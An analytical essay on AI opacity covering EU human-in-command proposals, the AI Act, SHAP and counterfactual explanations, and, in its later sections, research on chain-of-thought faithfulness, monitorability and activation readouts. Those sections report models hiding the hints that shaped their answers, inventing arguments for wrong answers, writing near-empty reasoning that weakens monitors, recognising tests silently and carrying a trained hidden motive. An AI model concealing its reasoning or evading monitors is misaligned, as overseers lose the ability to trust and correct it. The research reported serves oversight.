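# Human command and accountability as remedies for AI opacity: what they can and cannot guarantee

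## The proposal: human command and accountability where explanation falls short

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is opaque when the people who need to know why it gave an output cannot find out. Opacity is hardest to remove in machine learning, where a training procedure adjusts many numerical weights until the system's outputs match past examples. No programmer writes the resulting rule, and often nobody can state it. Public offices, banks and employers still use such systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a benefit, a loan or an interview.

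Between 2017 and 2019, two European bodies proposed that where an AI system's output cannot be explained, people should stay in command of whether, when and how anyone uses the system, and an identifiable person or organisation should answer for the results. The bodies were the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, trade unions and other civil-society groups, and an expert group that the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed in June 2018. Part of the proposal is now law in the EU's AI Act. That does not settle how much it can deliver, because assuring that somebody reviewed a file, kept a record or signed a decision is different from assuring that the decision was right.

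### A refused claim and the sources of opacity

In an invented case, a woman applies to a city benefits office for housing support and qualifies under the published rules. The office uses a machine-learning system, bought from a software company, that turns about 300 items from each applicant's file into a risk score between 0 and 1. Any application that scores above 0.75 goes to a caseworker with a recommendation to refuse. Hers scores 0.81. The caseworker can override the recommendation, but sees only the score and the file, notices nothing that plainly contradicts the score, and refuses the application. The office informs her by letter that her claim did not meet the criteria, but nobody can tell her which criteria when she asks.

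That silence has several possible reasons. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) gives a widely used classification of three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they must work to be useful. People who write about algorithms had tended not to distinguish these forms. The philosophy blog *Philosophical Disquisitions* (2016) admitted to the same mistake.

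Each form of opacity would look different to the applicant. With secrecy, the software company knows how the score is produced but will not tell her, perhaps because the weights are a trade secret or because the office fears that applicants would learn to game them. A court or regulator could order disclosure. With technical illiteracy, the company hands over everything, but the applicant receives a file of numbers she has no training to read, and she needs to pay an expert to interpret it.

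Neither remedy removes opacity that comes from the model itself. Even an expert with full access and plenty of time could not follow the calculation, because it is too large and too unlike a human reason. The effect of a recent change of address may depend on income, household size and everything else in the file. The 300 inputs form 44,850 possible pairs and about 4.5 million possible triples, and a learned model can be sensitive to any of them. Nothing inside the model need correspond to a sentence such as "your income was too high". Philosophical Disquisitions describes this as a mismatch between how humans and algorithms understand the world. That description is looser than Burrell's, and the problem does not depend on algorithms understanding anything.

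The classification matters for the European proposal because substituting human command for explanation is justified only when the opacity comes from the model itself. Organisations can choose to disclose what they keep secret, and people can be taught the technical knowledge they lack. If the benefits office tells the applicant that its system is a "black box" when the real obstacle is a confidentiality clause in the purchase contract, then human command is replacing an explanation that she could have had.

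The EESC's *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019) raises a further difficulty, which is that suppliers regularly update learned systems. Say the software company retrains the model each month on new files. Three months later the applicant appeals, an official runs her unchanged file through the system again, and it now scores 0.62, well under the threshold. The official has learned that today's model would have let her through, but still does not know why the earlier one did not. Unless somebody kept a copy of the earlier version, the calculation that led to her refusal no longer exists. Keeping old versions is cheap and at least gives an investigator something to examine, but it does not make those versions any easier to understand.

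### How human command became the answer

The EESC adopted its opinion, *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), on 31 May 2017. It wrote the opinion on its own initiative, and EESC opinions are not binding. The rapporteur, the member who drafts an opinion and speaks for it, was Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of the committee's Workers' Group. In the accompanying press release, the EESC's *Artificial Intelligence*, Muller called for a "human-in-command approach", by which she meant more than technical control. She said people should decide "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives", including which tasks to hand over and whether to accept systems that may put safety, privacy or autonomy at risk. In the housing case, the city council or the director of the benefits office would make that decision, and the caseworker handling the file would have no say in it.

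A year later, Muller had added a condition. *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* (Solal, 2018) reported her proposal that the degree of risk should determine who decides. Where the risk is high, a human being decides, perhaps with a machine's help. Elsewhere a machine may decide, but only if a human being can explain its "reasons", and for Muller this requirement called for someone "in command". Her 2018 version of command therefore included explanation rather than replacing it. Under her test, the benefits office could not have let a system settle claims if nobody could explain it. Muller also dismissed criminal liability for machines as absurd, because "there will always be a natural person to pursue".

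The expert group took a more permissive line. It released a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. The guidelines are voluntary and list seven requirements, starting with "human agency and oversight" and ending with "accountability". The group defined three arrangements for oversight.

| Arrangement | Definition in the 2019 guidelines | In the benefits office |
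|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system | A caseworker can change or stop each recommendation before it takes effect |
| Human on the loop | The capability for human intervention during the design cycle, together with monitoring of the system's operation | Staff help choose the inputs and the 0.75 threshold, then watch refusal rates |
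| Human in command | The capability to watch over everything the system does, its effects on the economy, society, law and ethics included, and to "decide when and how to use the system in any particular situation" | The council or director decides whether to score housing claims at all, and can withdraw the system |

The group added that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. The core of the definition of command leaves out Muller's "if", but the group went on to say that command can include deciding not to use a system in a given situation, how much discretion staff keep, and whether they can override an output. The three arrangements can also coexist. In the invented benefits office, a caseworker signs every refusal, so a human is in the loop by any standard, but the office still sent the wrong letter.

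Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, traced these terms through old engineering reports. "Human in the loop" grew out of work on missile fire control. The engineers Birmingham and Taylor, writing in 1954, treated the operator as a difficult component of the control system, because people change their behaviour to suit the task and the designer's equations then don't hold for them. Ideally, they wanted the human's job to be no more complex than that of a simple amplifier. The earliest distinct use of the phrase that Anderson and Fort could find in print is in a 1958 report of the US Naval Research Laboratory. "Human on the loop" appeared in 2000 in work on touch-feedback devices for exploring virtual museum objects, and only later came to mean watching over an automated process. Anderson and Fort conclude that the vocabulary reflects two incompatible views of the human, as a part to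 be simplified and if possible removed, and as an overseer standing outside the machine.

Their dating of "human in command" needs correcting. They write that the expert group appears to have coined or borrowed the term in 2019, and concede in a footnote that they found online references from 2017, which they connect with the group's development. But the EESC used the term in May 2017, a year before the Commission appointed the group, and repeated the demand in a position paper of January 2019 (EESC, 2019), before the final guidelines came out. Muller also told Solal in 2018 that the Commission had taken up her suggestions almost entirely. It is therefore much more likely that the group borrowed the term. This matters because the group adopted the breadth of the idea without the condition that somebody be able to explain the machine.

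Anderson and Fort also object to that breadth. Because the term covers every problem an AI system might cause, an engineer told to "design this system according to HIC" (their abbreviation for human in command) would not know what to do. Their example is the power to switch off. When a system is deeply integrated into a factory's production line, "shut off the AI" does not solve most of the faults that come up, and relying on it gives "a false sense of security". This objection seems right about engineering specifications, but it has less force against what Muller described in 2017, which was a duty on institutions to make a choice and take responsibility for it.

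### What the guidelines offer instead of an explanation

The expert group accepted that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output, or which combination of inputs contributed to it. It said these "black box" algorithms may require other measures instead of an explanation, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. Its examples were traceability (records of the data and steps behind an output), auditability (the ability of assessors to examine the algorithm, data and design process) and open communication about what the system can and cannot do. How far these measures are needed depends on the context and on how much damage a wrong output would cause.

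In the housing case, the office could then show the applicant that her file entered the system on a certain date, that version 14 of the model produced the score, that an outside assessor had examined the model in the spring, and that the supplier advertises a known error rate. She might reasonably reply that she still does not know why she was refused or what to dispute. The measures are more useful to an auditor, who may well find a pattern across thousands of refusals that no single applicant could see. But the audit may take months, and she has to pay rent in the meantime.

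The group also held that, other things being equal, the less oversight a human being can exercise over a system, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance it needs. This rule is sensible in that it recognises that people will sometimes be unable to intervene and calls for other safeguards to compensate. But the guidelines provide no way to work out how much extra testing would make up for, say, a caseworker having only four minutes per file. In July 2020 the group published a final assessment list that developers and deployers fill in about themselves, so in practice the organisation that wants to use the system makes much of this judgement itself.

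The EESC replied to the guidelines, and to the Commission's communication about them, in October 2019. It had a different rapporteur this time, Franca Salis-Madinier, and the plenary adopted her text by 198 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. On explanation, the EESC had moved to the expert group's position. It wanted systems to be explainable but accepted that some are not, such as those built on deep learning (machine learning with many layers of weights). It said that users of those systems must instead be told about their limitations and risks, and that people must in any case remain free to decide differently from the system.

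The committee did not apply this evenly. It demanded that systems used to manage, evaluate or oversee workers be explainable and transparent in how they work, with known parameters, and it offered no fallback for hard cases. Under these passages, a caseworker whose performance was rated by software would be entitled to an explanation, while the housing applicant would be entitled to a notice about limitations. The stated reason for the stricter rule is trust between management and staff. It is hard to see why someone whose rent depends on the score should get less.

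The EESC is more sceptical about accountability in this opinion than in its predecessor. Paragraph 4.7.1 observes that machine-learning systems change regularly and that their decisions cannot be explained in simple terms. It adds that oversight "may not be sufficient to define who is responsible" or to build trust. The EESC recommends rules that hold natural persons or legal entities responsible for breaches of the requirements, and it would rather rely on trustworthy companies and professionals than on algorithms.

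This doubt is only about who is responsible; the same opinion more or less takes for granted that overseers can catch mistakes. It also undercuts Muller's confidence of the year before that there would always be somebody to pursue, because there may be too many candidates. The caseworker followed the score, the office followed the supplier's instructions, and the supplier will point out that a caseworker was there to check, so adding an overseer gives the others one more person to blame.

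### The AI Act

Some of this has since become binding. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, places its heaviest duties on two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first group is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit assessment, education and law enforcement. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, includes access to essential services among these uses, which covers a system that scores claims for housing support. The second group is AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

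The EU AI Act places duties on two main parties, providers and deployers, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as developers and users. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it under its own authority. In the housing case, the software company is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer. An office that built its own model would be both. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them (Article 14), and deployers must assign people to carry out that oversight.

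None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026 for the listed uses, but after technical standards and national authorities ran late, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators chose fixed dates rather than tying them to the arrival of the standards, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The dates had not changed again when the Irish law firm William Fry published *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) on 3 December 2026. A system already on the market before its date generally stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, although a separate provision covers systems meant for public authorities, such as the one in the benefits office.

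### The argument, premise by premise

Neither the EESC nor the expert group set out its reasoning as a formal argument. A fair reconstruction would run as follows.

1. For some outputs of some learned systems, nobody can give a faithful explanation, one that reports what actually produced the output.
2. A person with authority can decide whether, when and how an organisation uses the system, and can correct its errors.
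3. An identifiable person or organisation answers for any harm.
4. Therefore organisations may use such systems, even for decisions that matter to people's lives.

The conclusion needs one more premise, that command and accountability together do what an explanation would have done, or enough of it. In the housing case, an explanation would show the applicant which fact to dispute, give the caseworker a reason to distrust the score, and help the software company find the fault and fix it for the next applicant. Command and accountability might do some of these things by other means, but there is no reason to assume in advance that they do all of them.

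The proposal has respectable precedents. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, because it plainly helped. People accept decisions from human officials whose real motives nobody can inspect, as long as they can appeal. If good results and a right to appeal are enough in those cases, demanding a full explanation from software can look like a double standard.

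Premise 1 is safe in this modest form. The EESC's wording in paragraph 4.7.1 is too sweeping because it covers all machine learning, including points tables and short decision trees learned from data, which can fit on one page and be read by anybody. Since some learned models are readable, the question is whether the benefits office had to buy an unreadable one. The answer depends on how well readable models perform and on what explanation methods can recover from unreadable ones.

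Most of the difficulty is in premise 2, which combines two different abilities. A director deciding whether to use a system needs to know how it performs over many cases, and tests can show that without explaining how the system works. This is the part the aspirin comparison supports. A caseworker can correct an error only by knowing that a particular output is wrong. If premise 1 holds, the caseworker cannot learn this by inspecting the system's reasons and must find out some other way.

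A caseworker can sometimes catch a mistaken recommendation without an explanation of the score. If the score is supposed to reflect whether the applicant qualifies under the published rules, a caseworker with time and permission can check her tenancy and income against those rules and see that the recommendation is wrong. But if the score predicts whether she will fail to report a change of income next year, no document in the file can show today that 0.81 is wrong, and if the office refuses her, it will never find out. Opacity therefore hinders correction most where nobody has an independent way to tell whether a score is right, as is the case with many risk scores.

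Premise 3 holds up better if "answers" means paying compensation, since an organisation can compensate people for a harm it cannot explain. The EESC pointed to existing EU law on defective products, under which a producer can be liable without fault, and asked for liability rules adapted to AI. Giving reasons is harder, because a director whom the city council summons to justify the refusal has only the same score that the caseworker had.

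### Procedural and outcome guarantees

Distinguishing procedural guarantees from outcome guarantees makes the premises easier to judge. A procedural guarantee means that someone takes a required step, such as reviewing a decision, keeping a record or naming a responsible person. For example, a benefits office might guarantee that a caseworker reviews every refusal. An outcome guarantee means that the result is correct or harmless, for example that no household that qualifies goes without support.

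A little arithmetic shows how far apart they can lie. Suppose that the benefits office handles 20,000 applications a year and that the system wrongly recommends refusal in 1,000 of them. Caseworkers review every recommendation and reverse a share *c* of the wrong ones. The number of households wrongly refused is then

1,000 × (1 − *c*).

That makes 100 households if *c* is 0.9 and 900 if *c* is 0.1. Either way, the office has kept its promise of human review in full, and its records would look the same. Caseworkers may also add errors by overturning some sound recommendations. The promise sets the number of reviews but not *c*, so only measuring *c* can show what the reviews achieve.

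Nearly everything the expert group offered in place of an explanation is procedural. Records, audits and notices about limitations are steps an organisation can take, and prove it has taken, whatever happens to the applicant. The "trusted-AI Business Certificate" that the EESC wanted for companies that comply with the rules is also procedural. Testing comes closest to the outcome, but it measures how often a system is right, and a system that is right in 95 per cent of cases may still be wrong in the applicant's case.

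Procedures are still worth having. An inspector can check the same day whether a review took place, but whether a decision was correct may not be known for years, or ever. People are also owed some procedures regardless of the result, as an applicant has a claim to a hearing even if she would lose it. And nobody could measure outcomes without a record or a named official. But it is a mistake to treat a completed procedure as proof of a good result. The Commission seems aware of this danger. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems considers a tool's actual influence on employment decisions, and a tool will not necessarily fall outside the high-risk class just because a human formally makes the final decision.

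Premises 2 and 3 can each be read as a claim about procedure or about outcomes, and much of the proposal's appeal comes from switching between the two readings. The procedural claims are easy to make true, since the office need only appoint a reviewer and name a company, but this doesn't assure the applicant that she will get the support she qualifies for. Claims about outcomes would support the conclusion, but they require evidence of how often reviewers catch a wrong score and whether the applicant can make anyone answer for it.

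## Explanation: what can be said about why a model gave an output

When the housing applicant asks why the office refused her, she could be asking how the scoring model works in general, which items in her file most affected her score, what change would have brought it under the threshold, or whether the refusal was right. People call an answer to any of these questions an explanation. A supplier can answer one well and ignore the rest, and the applicant may not notice that hers is unanswered.

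| Question | A possible answer in the housing case | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model work in general? | "Scores rise with the number of past claims, more steeply for applicants under 25" | An auditor, or the director who decides whether to use the system |
| Which inputs drove this output? | "Her income and her postcode raised the score most" | The overseer, who reviews outputs and can override them (here, the caseworker) |
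| What change would have altered it? | "With nine more months at her present address, she would have scored under 0.75" | The affected person |
| Was the output justified? | "She meets every condition in the published rules, so the refusal was wrong" | A court or appeal body |

How the software works does not determine whether the refusal was justified. A court can overturn the decision without examining the model if it finds that the applicant met every condition. If she claimed discrimination, for instance because the model used her postcode as a proxy for her ethnic origin, the court would need to know what determined the score. Even if the office described its model perfectly, the description might reveal a rule that no housing office should apply.

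### Sharing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input (or "feature") a share of one output. The best-known approach uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payout among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method that treats the inputs as the players and the model's score as the payout.

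A much smaller model than the one in the benefits office might use only income and postcode to score risk from 0 (lowest) to 100 (highest). When a fact is unknown, the software averages the score over other applicants' values for that fact. For our applicant, the score is 40 with neither fact known, 60 with income alone, 50 with postcode alone and 90 with both. So her two facts together account for 50 points.

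How much income adds to the output depends on whether the software receives it before or after the postcode. Income's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders of the inputs.

| Order | Income adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 60 − 40 = 20 | 90 − 60 = 30 |
| Postcode first | 90 − 50 = 40 | 50 − 40 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

Income therefore receives 30 points and postcode 20. With *n* features, the share of feature *i* is

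φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

S is any set of features without *i*, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the score when the software is given only those features. The sum runs over every such set. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee argue that, among methods that add up contributions, only this formula has three desirable properties. The shares add up exactly to the difference between the score and the starting average. An absent feature gets a share of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes more, its share does not fall. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) treats the first property as what sets Shapley values apart from LIME, an older method that fits a simple model around one case and doesn't guarantee that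 the effects add up.

Two features require four scores. The 300 items in the benefits office's files would require 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so in practice the software estimates Shapley values. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), calculating them exactly is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast for every model as the number of features grows. The general-purpose approximations assume that features are independent and the model is linear. Neither assumption is safe for housing files, where income and postcode tend to be correlated.

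### What the shares leave out

The figures 30 and 20 do not show the interaction between the two facts. Alone, income adds 20 points and postcode adds 10, but together they add 50. The extra 20 points arise only when both are present, and the Shapley calculation splits them evenly. A second model scores the same applicant at 40 with neither fact, 70 with income alone, 60 with postcode alone and 90 with both. It has no interaction, yet it also gives income 30 and postcode 20. If the office refuses anyone above 65 and withholds her postcode from the system, the first model scores her at 60 and she passes, while the second scores her at 70 and she fails. The explanation is the same for both models, so she would also need to know which one scored her to tell whether she would have passed without her postcode.

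The shares also depend on the starting point, or baseline. Suppose the office compares her only with applicants from her own district, where incomes are spread as they are across the city. Everyone in the comparison now has her postcode, so the score starts at 50 with neither fact known and rises to 90 with her income. Income receives all 40 points and postcode none. The office could then tell her, with correct arithmetic, that her postcode played no part, although the model and her file have not changed.

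The software can also fill in a missing fact in different ways. If income is known and postcode is not, it can average over the postcodes of all applicants, or only over those of applicants with a similar income. The two averages differ when income and postcode are related. *GRANITE* (2026) gives another example, in which attributions disagree about a feature that enters the model linearly, solely because features depend on one another.

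The calculation also doesn't show whether the model may use postcode at all. Twenty points might be proper if postcode reflects local rents, or unlawful if it stands in for ethnic origin. A small share doesn't make using postcode acceptable either, since 2 points are enough to refuse somebody who would otherwise have been just under the threshold.

### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation gives the affected person a more direct answer by naming the values that led to a score and a different set of values that would have led to another score, with everything else unchanged. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a refused loan where the applicant's income was £30,000 and the bank would have made an offer at £45,000. They wanted explanations to help a person understand a decision,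 contest it, and learn what to change to get a better result in future, and they held that none of these aims requires describing the model's internal logic.

One refusal can have many counterfactuals that are all true, because there are many ways to cross a threshold. The housing applicant, who scored 0.81, might have passed if she had lived at her address for 14 months instead of 5, or had £900 in savings instead of £500, or lived two streets away in the next postcode. Changing two items at once gives thousands more possibilities.

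Wachter and colleagues describe the ideal counterfactual as the smallest change that gives the other result, but "smallest" requires a common scale for months and pounds. One scale divides each change by the typical spread among applicants. If that spread is 36 months for time at an address and £800 for savings, the nine months come to 0.25 and the £400 to 0.5, so the address change is smaller. Another scale is the time each change would take her. If she can save £100 a month, she reaches the savings figure in four months and the residence figure in nine, so the savings change is smaller. Nothing about the model makes one scale more correct than the other. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice open and suggest giving people a varied set of counterfactuals, chosen with regard to what they can change.

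The factors a claimant can contest are often different from those she can change. The statement about the next postcode is useless as advice because she won't move two streets for a housing claim, but her lawyer would want it more than the other two statements. If the office sent her only the advice about savings, it would be giving her a true explanation but withholding the one that might win her appeal.

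Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual, which is not true of most other explanations. An official changes 5 months to 14, runs the file again and sees whether the score drops. This limits the claim that nobody can explain an opaque model, because an experiment can establish that the output depends on a particular fact even when nobody can follow the calculation. The result holds only for the version tested, and a monthly retraining could make it obsolete before she has saved the £400. It also describes only the model. Wachter and colleagues compare such statements to reports of what somebody believes, which need not match reality, and give the example of a person who trusts someone for being a Capricorn. Even if "You would have passed if you had been born in January" accurately explained a score, it would be a good reason to reject that score.

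### Explanations that disagree, and who can shape them

Different attribution methods often give different answers for the same output, which suggests that they don't all recover one underlying fact. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four benchmarks in 2022. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises their result as median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods widely treated as interchangeable. A rank correlation is 1 when two methods put the features in the same order of importance and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The same paper cites a proof that no attribution method can have all of a short list of desirable properties, so better engineering won't eliminate the disagreement.

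It also offers a partial defence of the methods. Some of them measure how sharply the output reacts to a tiny change in an input, while SHAP measures how far the output moves from a baseline. These are different quantities, so we shouldn't expect them to match. Disagreement points to an unstable method only when the baseline, the output and the treatment of missing features are the same. This defence seems right, but it won't help a caseworker whose screen shows a list headed "main reasons" and nothing about what the software measured.

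Later work applies the same explanation method to different models. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained several types of model on 24 datasets and compared the SHAP rankings of models that made the same predictions. Of 93,510 comparisons, 35.4 per cent had a rank correlation below 0.5. Rankings mostly agreed between models of the same type, and most of the disagreement was between types, such as linear and tree-based models. In the paper's example, both types rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor is prior convictions for one (38 per cent) and age for the other (42 per cent).

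This is a single-author preprint, and its title slightly overstates the result, because two models can reach the same verdict in different ways, and a faithful method should then produce different attributions. The finding still refutes the common assumption that an attribution reveals something about the defendant that any good model would find. Whoever chooses between two equally accurate models therefore also chooses the reasons people will hear and, as Thackshanaramana notes, the changes those people would have to make to get another result.

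Some explanations fail in the opposite way, by staying the same when they should change. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classification. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two such maps for one photograph of a dog, one as evidence that it shows a Siberian husky and the other as evidence that it shows a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same. Rudin explains that saliency maps tend to highlight edges, so they could look equally sensible for a model that was always wrong. One photograph can't show how common this is, but it does show that a plausible map is weak evidence about the model. Rudin says researchers usually display only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem.

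An interested party can most easily shape an explanation through the choice of baseline, which removed the postcode from the applicant's explanation above. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which compares baselines on radar images of floods, notes that this choice can strongly affect an attribution. The benefits office could try several defensible baselines and print the explanation it preferred, without falsifying anything. An auditor can guard against this by making the office set and publish the baseline before any dispute arises.

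People outside an organisation can make a similar mistake in good faith. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the outputs of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Its model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model can imitate COMPAS by using race even if COMPAS never does. Her objection about faithfulness is sound, but it does not show that the scores were fair, because a tool can burden one racial group heavily without using race as an input.

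### When a language model gives its own reasons

Many large language models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before the answer, but the reasons given there can be true and plausible and still omit something that changed the answer. Suppose that the benefits office replaces its scoring system with such a model, which recommends refusing an application and gives as its reason that the applicant's savings exceed a limit. The savings do exceed the limit. But the file also contains a former caseworker's note, "probably fraudulent", which the chain of thought doesn't mention, and deleting the note changes the recommendation to approval.

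Researchers test stated reasoning in much the same way, by changing something and checking whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the reasoning, for instance by inserting mistakes or rewording it. If the answer stayed the same despite the mistakes, the stated steps had probably not produced it. Answers depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and very little in others, and on most tasks the reasoning of larger, more capable models was less faithful.

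Those models predate today's reasoning models, which developers train specifically to reason at length. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, put cues into multiple-choice questions and found that three reasoning models described the influence of the cues much more reliably than ordinary models did. A similar test, published in April 2025 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 still often omitted such influences. The researchers added a hint about the answer to each question, for example that a Stanford professor favoured option A. In cases where the model had used the hint, it appeared in Claude's chain of thought 25 per cent of the time and in R1's 39 per cent of the time. For a group of more troubling hints, including one that presented the answer as the product of unauthorised access,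 the figures were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1.

The unfaithful chains of thought were on average longer than the faithful ones, so brevity was not the reason they were unfaithful. More training on hard mathematics and coding problems improved faithfulness at first, but it levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another. In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do so in over 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the test settings the chain of thought mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time. Often it contained an invented argument for the wrong answer.

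Anthropic noted that the setting was contrived, the questions were multiple-choice, and the tasks were easy enough for the models to do without written reasoning. On harder tasks, models might have to write out more of their real reasoning. The percentages also depend on what the judge counts as admitting to a hint, so they are better evidence that omission is common than of a fixed rate for either model. The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in ordinary use, such as different arguments that support the same answer to logically opposed questions, and finds that models trained to reason do better but are still not entirely faithful.

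Since then, attention has shifted from faithfulness towards monitorability, which is how well a person or a second model can work out what a model did from the available text. *Lie to Me* (2026) credits earlier work with the distinction and with the finding that a model can appear faithful but still be hard to monitor because its reasoning omits a key factor. Monitorability is the more practical measure for the overseer. A caseworker needs the text to reveal that the fraud note mattered, but doesn't need a transcript of everything that happened inside the model.

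The most recent evidence is discouraging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought was less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model had more control over what appeared there. OpenAI cautioned that its evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. It also reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall.

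But the decline also appeared when nobody asked the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model, the monitor, tried to answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced it. When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some nearly empty, that left out or weakened the evidence. The gap narrowed when the reasoning was longer, but it persisted in a few settings. In one set of health questions, for example, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, while the chain of thought gave a rationale that appeared independent of the change.

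When the monitor could see only actions and final answers, it did better with Astra than with Sol. Some of that improvement was real, because Astra's final answers more often cited the information that had influenced them. But Astra was still generally harder to monitor than Sol when the monitor could see everything. An office that relies on written reasoning therefore cannot assume that a newer model's explanations will be better, even if its behavior is. It would have to measure monitorability again after every change of model.

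### Reading a model's internals

Researchers can look inside a model if the text it writes might leave out what mattered. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a way to turn these into English. One copy of the model converts an activation into a passage of text, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The two copies are trained to make the rebuilt activation closely match the original. The trained pairs recovered 0.6 to 0.8 of the variation in the activations, where 0 is equivalent to always guessing the average and 1 is perfect reconstruction.

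The method has already helped find the cause of a fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The readouts suggested that the model was representing the user as a non-native speaker, which led the researchers to malformed training examples that paired a question translated into English with an untranslated answer. This explanation is useful to a developer, who can repair the data.

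Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that some readouts showed signs that a model was treating a situation as a test, although it never wrote this in its chain of thought. These signs appeared in 16 per cent of readouts in a test of destructive actions during coding, 26 per cent on a standard set of programming problems, and under 1 per cent in a sample of real use. Anthropic also trained a model to have a hidden motive and set an automated investigator to find it. The investigator succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the readouts, and less than 3 per cent of the time without them. The readouts helped, but the investigator still failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts.

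The readouts can also be false. Some mention phrases that appear nowhere in the text the model was processing. Readers can catch these errors by checking the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem is the training goal. Successful reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but the text may still describe it incorrectly. "The man with the dog" can identify a colleague at a party even if the dog belongs to his sister. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence from a closely related system by Chalnev, whose explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates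 95.7 per cent of the time. Yet simple statistical classifiers were better than the system at sorting the same activations into categories. Chalnev took the high score mostly as confirmation that the reconstruction cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

The objection is a strong reason to doubt any single readout, but it doesn't show that the method is useless, since the Russian answers led the researchers to a fault they could verify in the training data. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the training signal so that a text has to distinguish whole ranges of possible activations, which slowed the growth of invented claims in three families of models. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether readouts could reveal that a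 hint had misled a model or that it had silently made something up. Their extensions to the method improved the results and reduced false claims, but long training made performance worse on some of these tests, so better reconstruction evidently does not guarantee a better explanation.

Intervention gives firmer evidence. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) identifies internal patterns, each linked to a word. When Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. This is the same kind of test as changing a fact in the applicant's file, but it changes a step inside the calculation.

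It has limits too. These patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model was processing a Spanish passage, it called the language French but kept writing fluent Spanish. So a pattern can control one output without controlling another that seems to depend on the same fact. This work also requires access to the model's internals and a team of specialists. A benefits office that rents a model from a supplier has neither, and the caseworker could not use the readouts in the time available for each file.

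### Rudin's alternative: models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that when a decision has serious consequences, organisations should stop trying to explain black boxes and use inherently interpretable models, such as points tables and short lists of rules. Such a model serves as its own explanation, so the explanation is faithful to how the model works.

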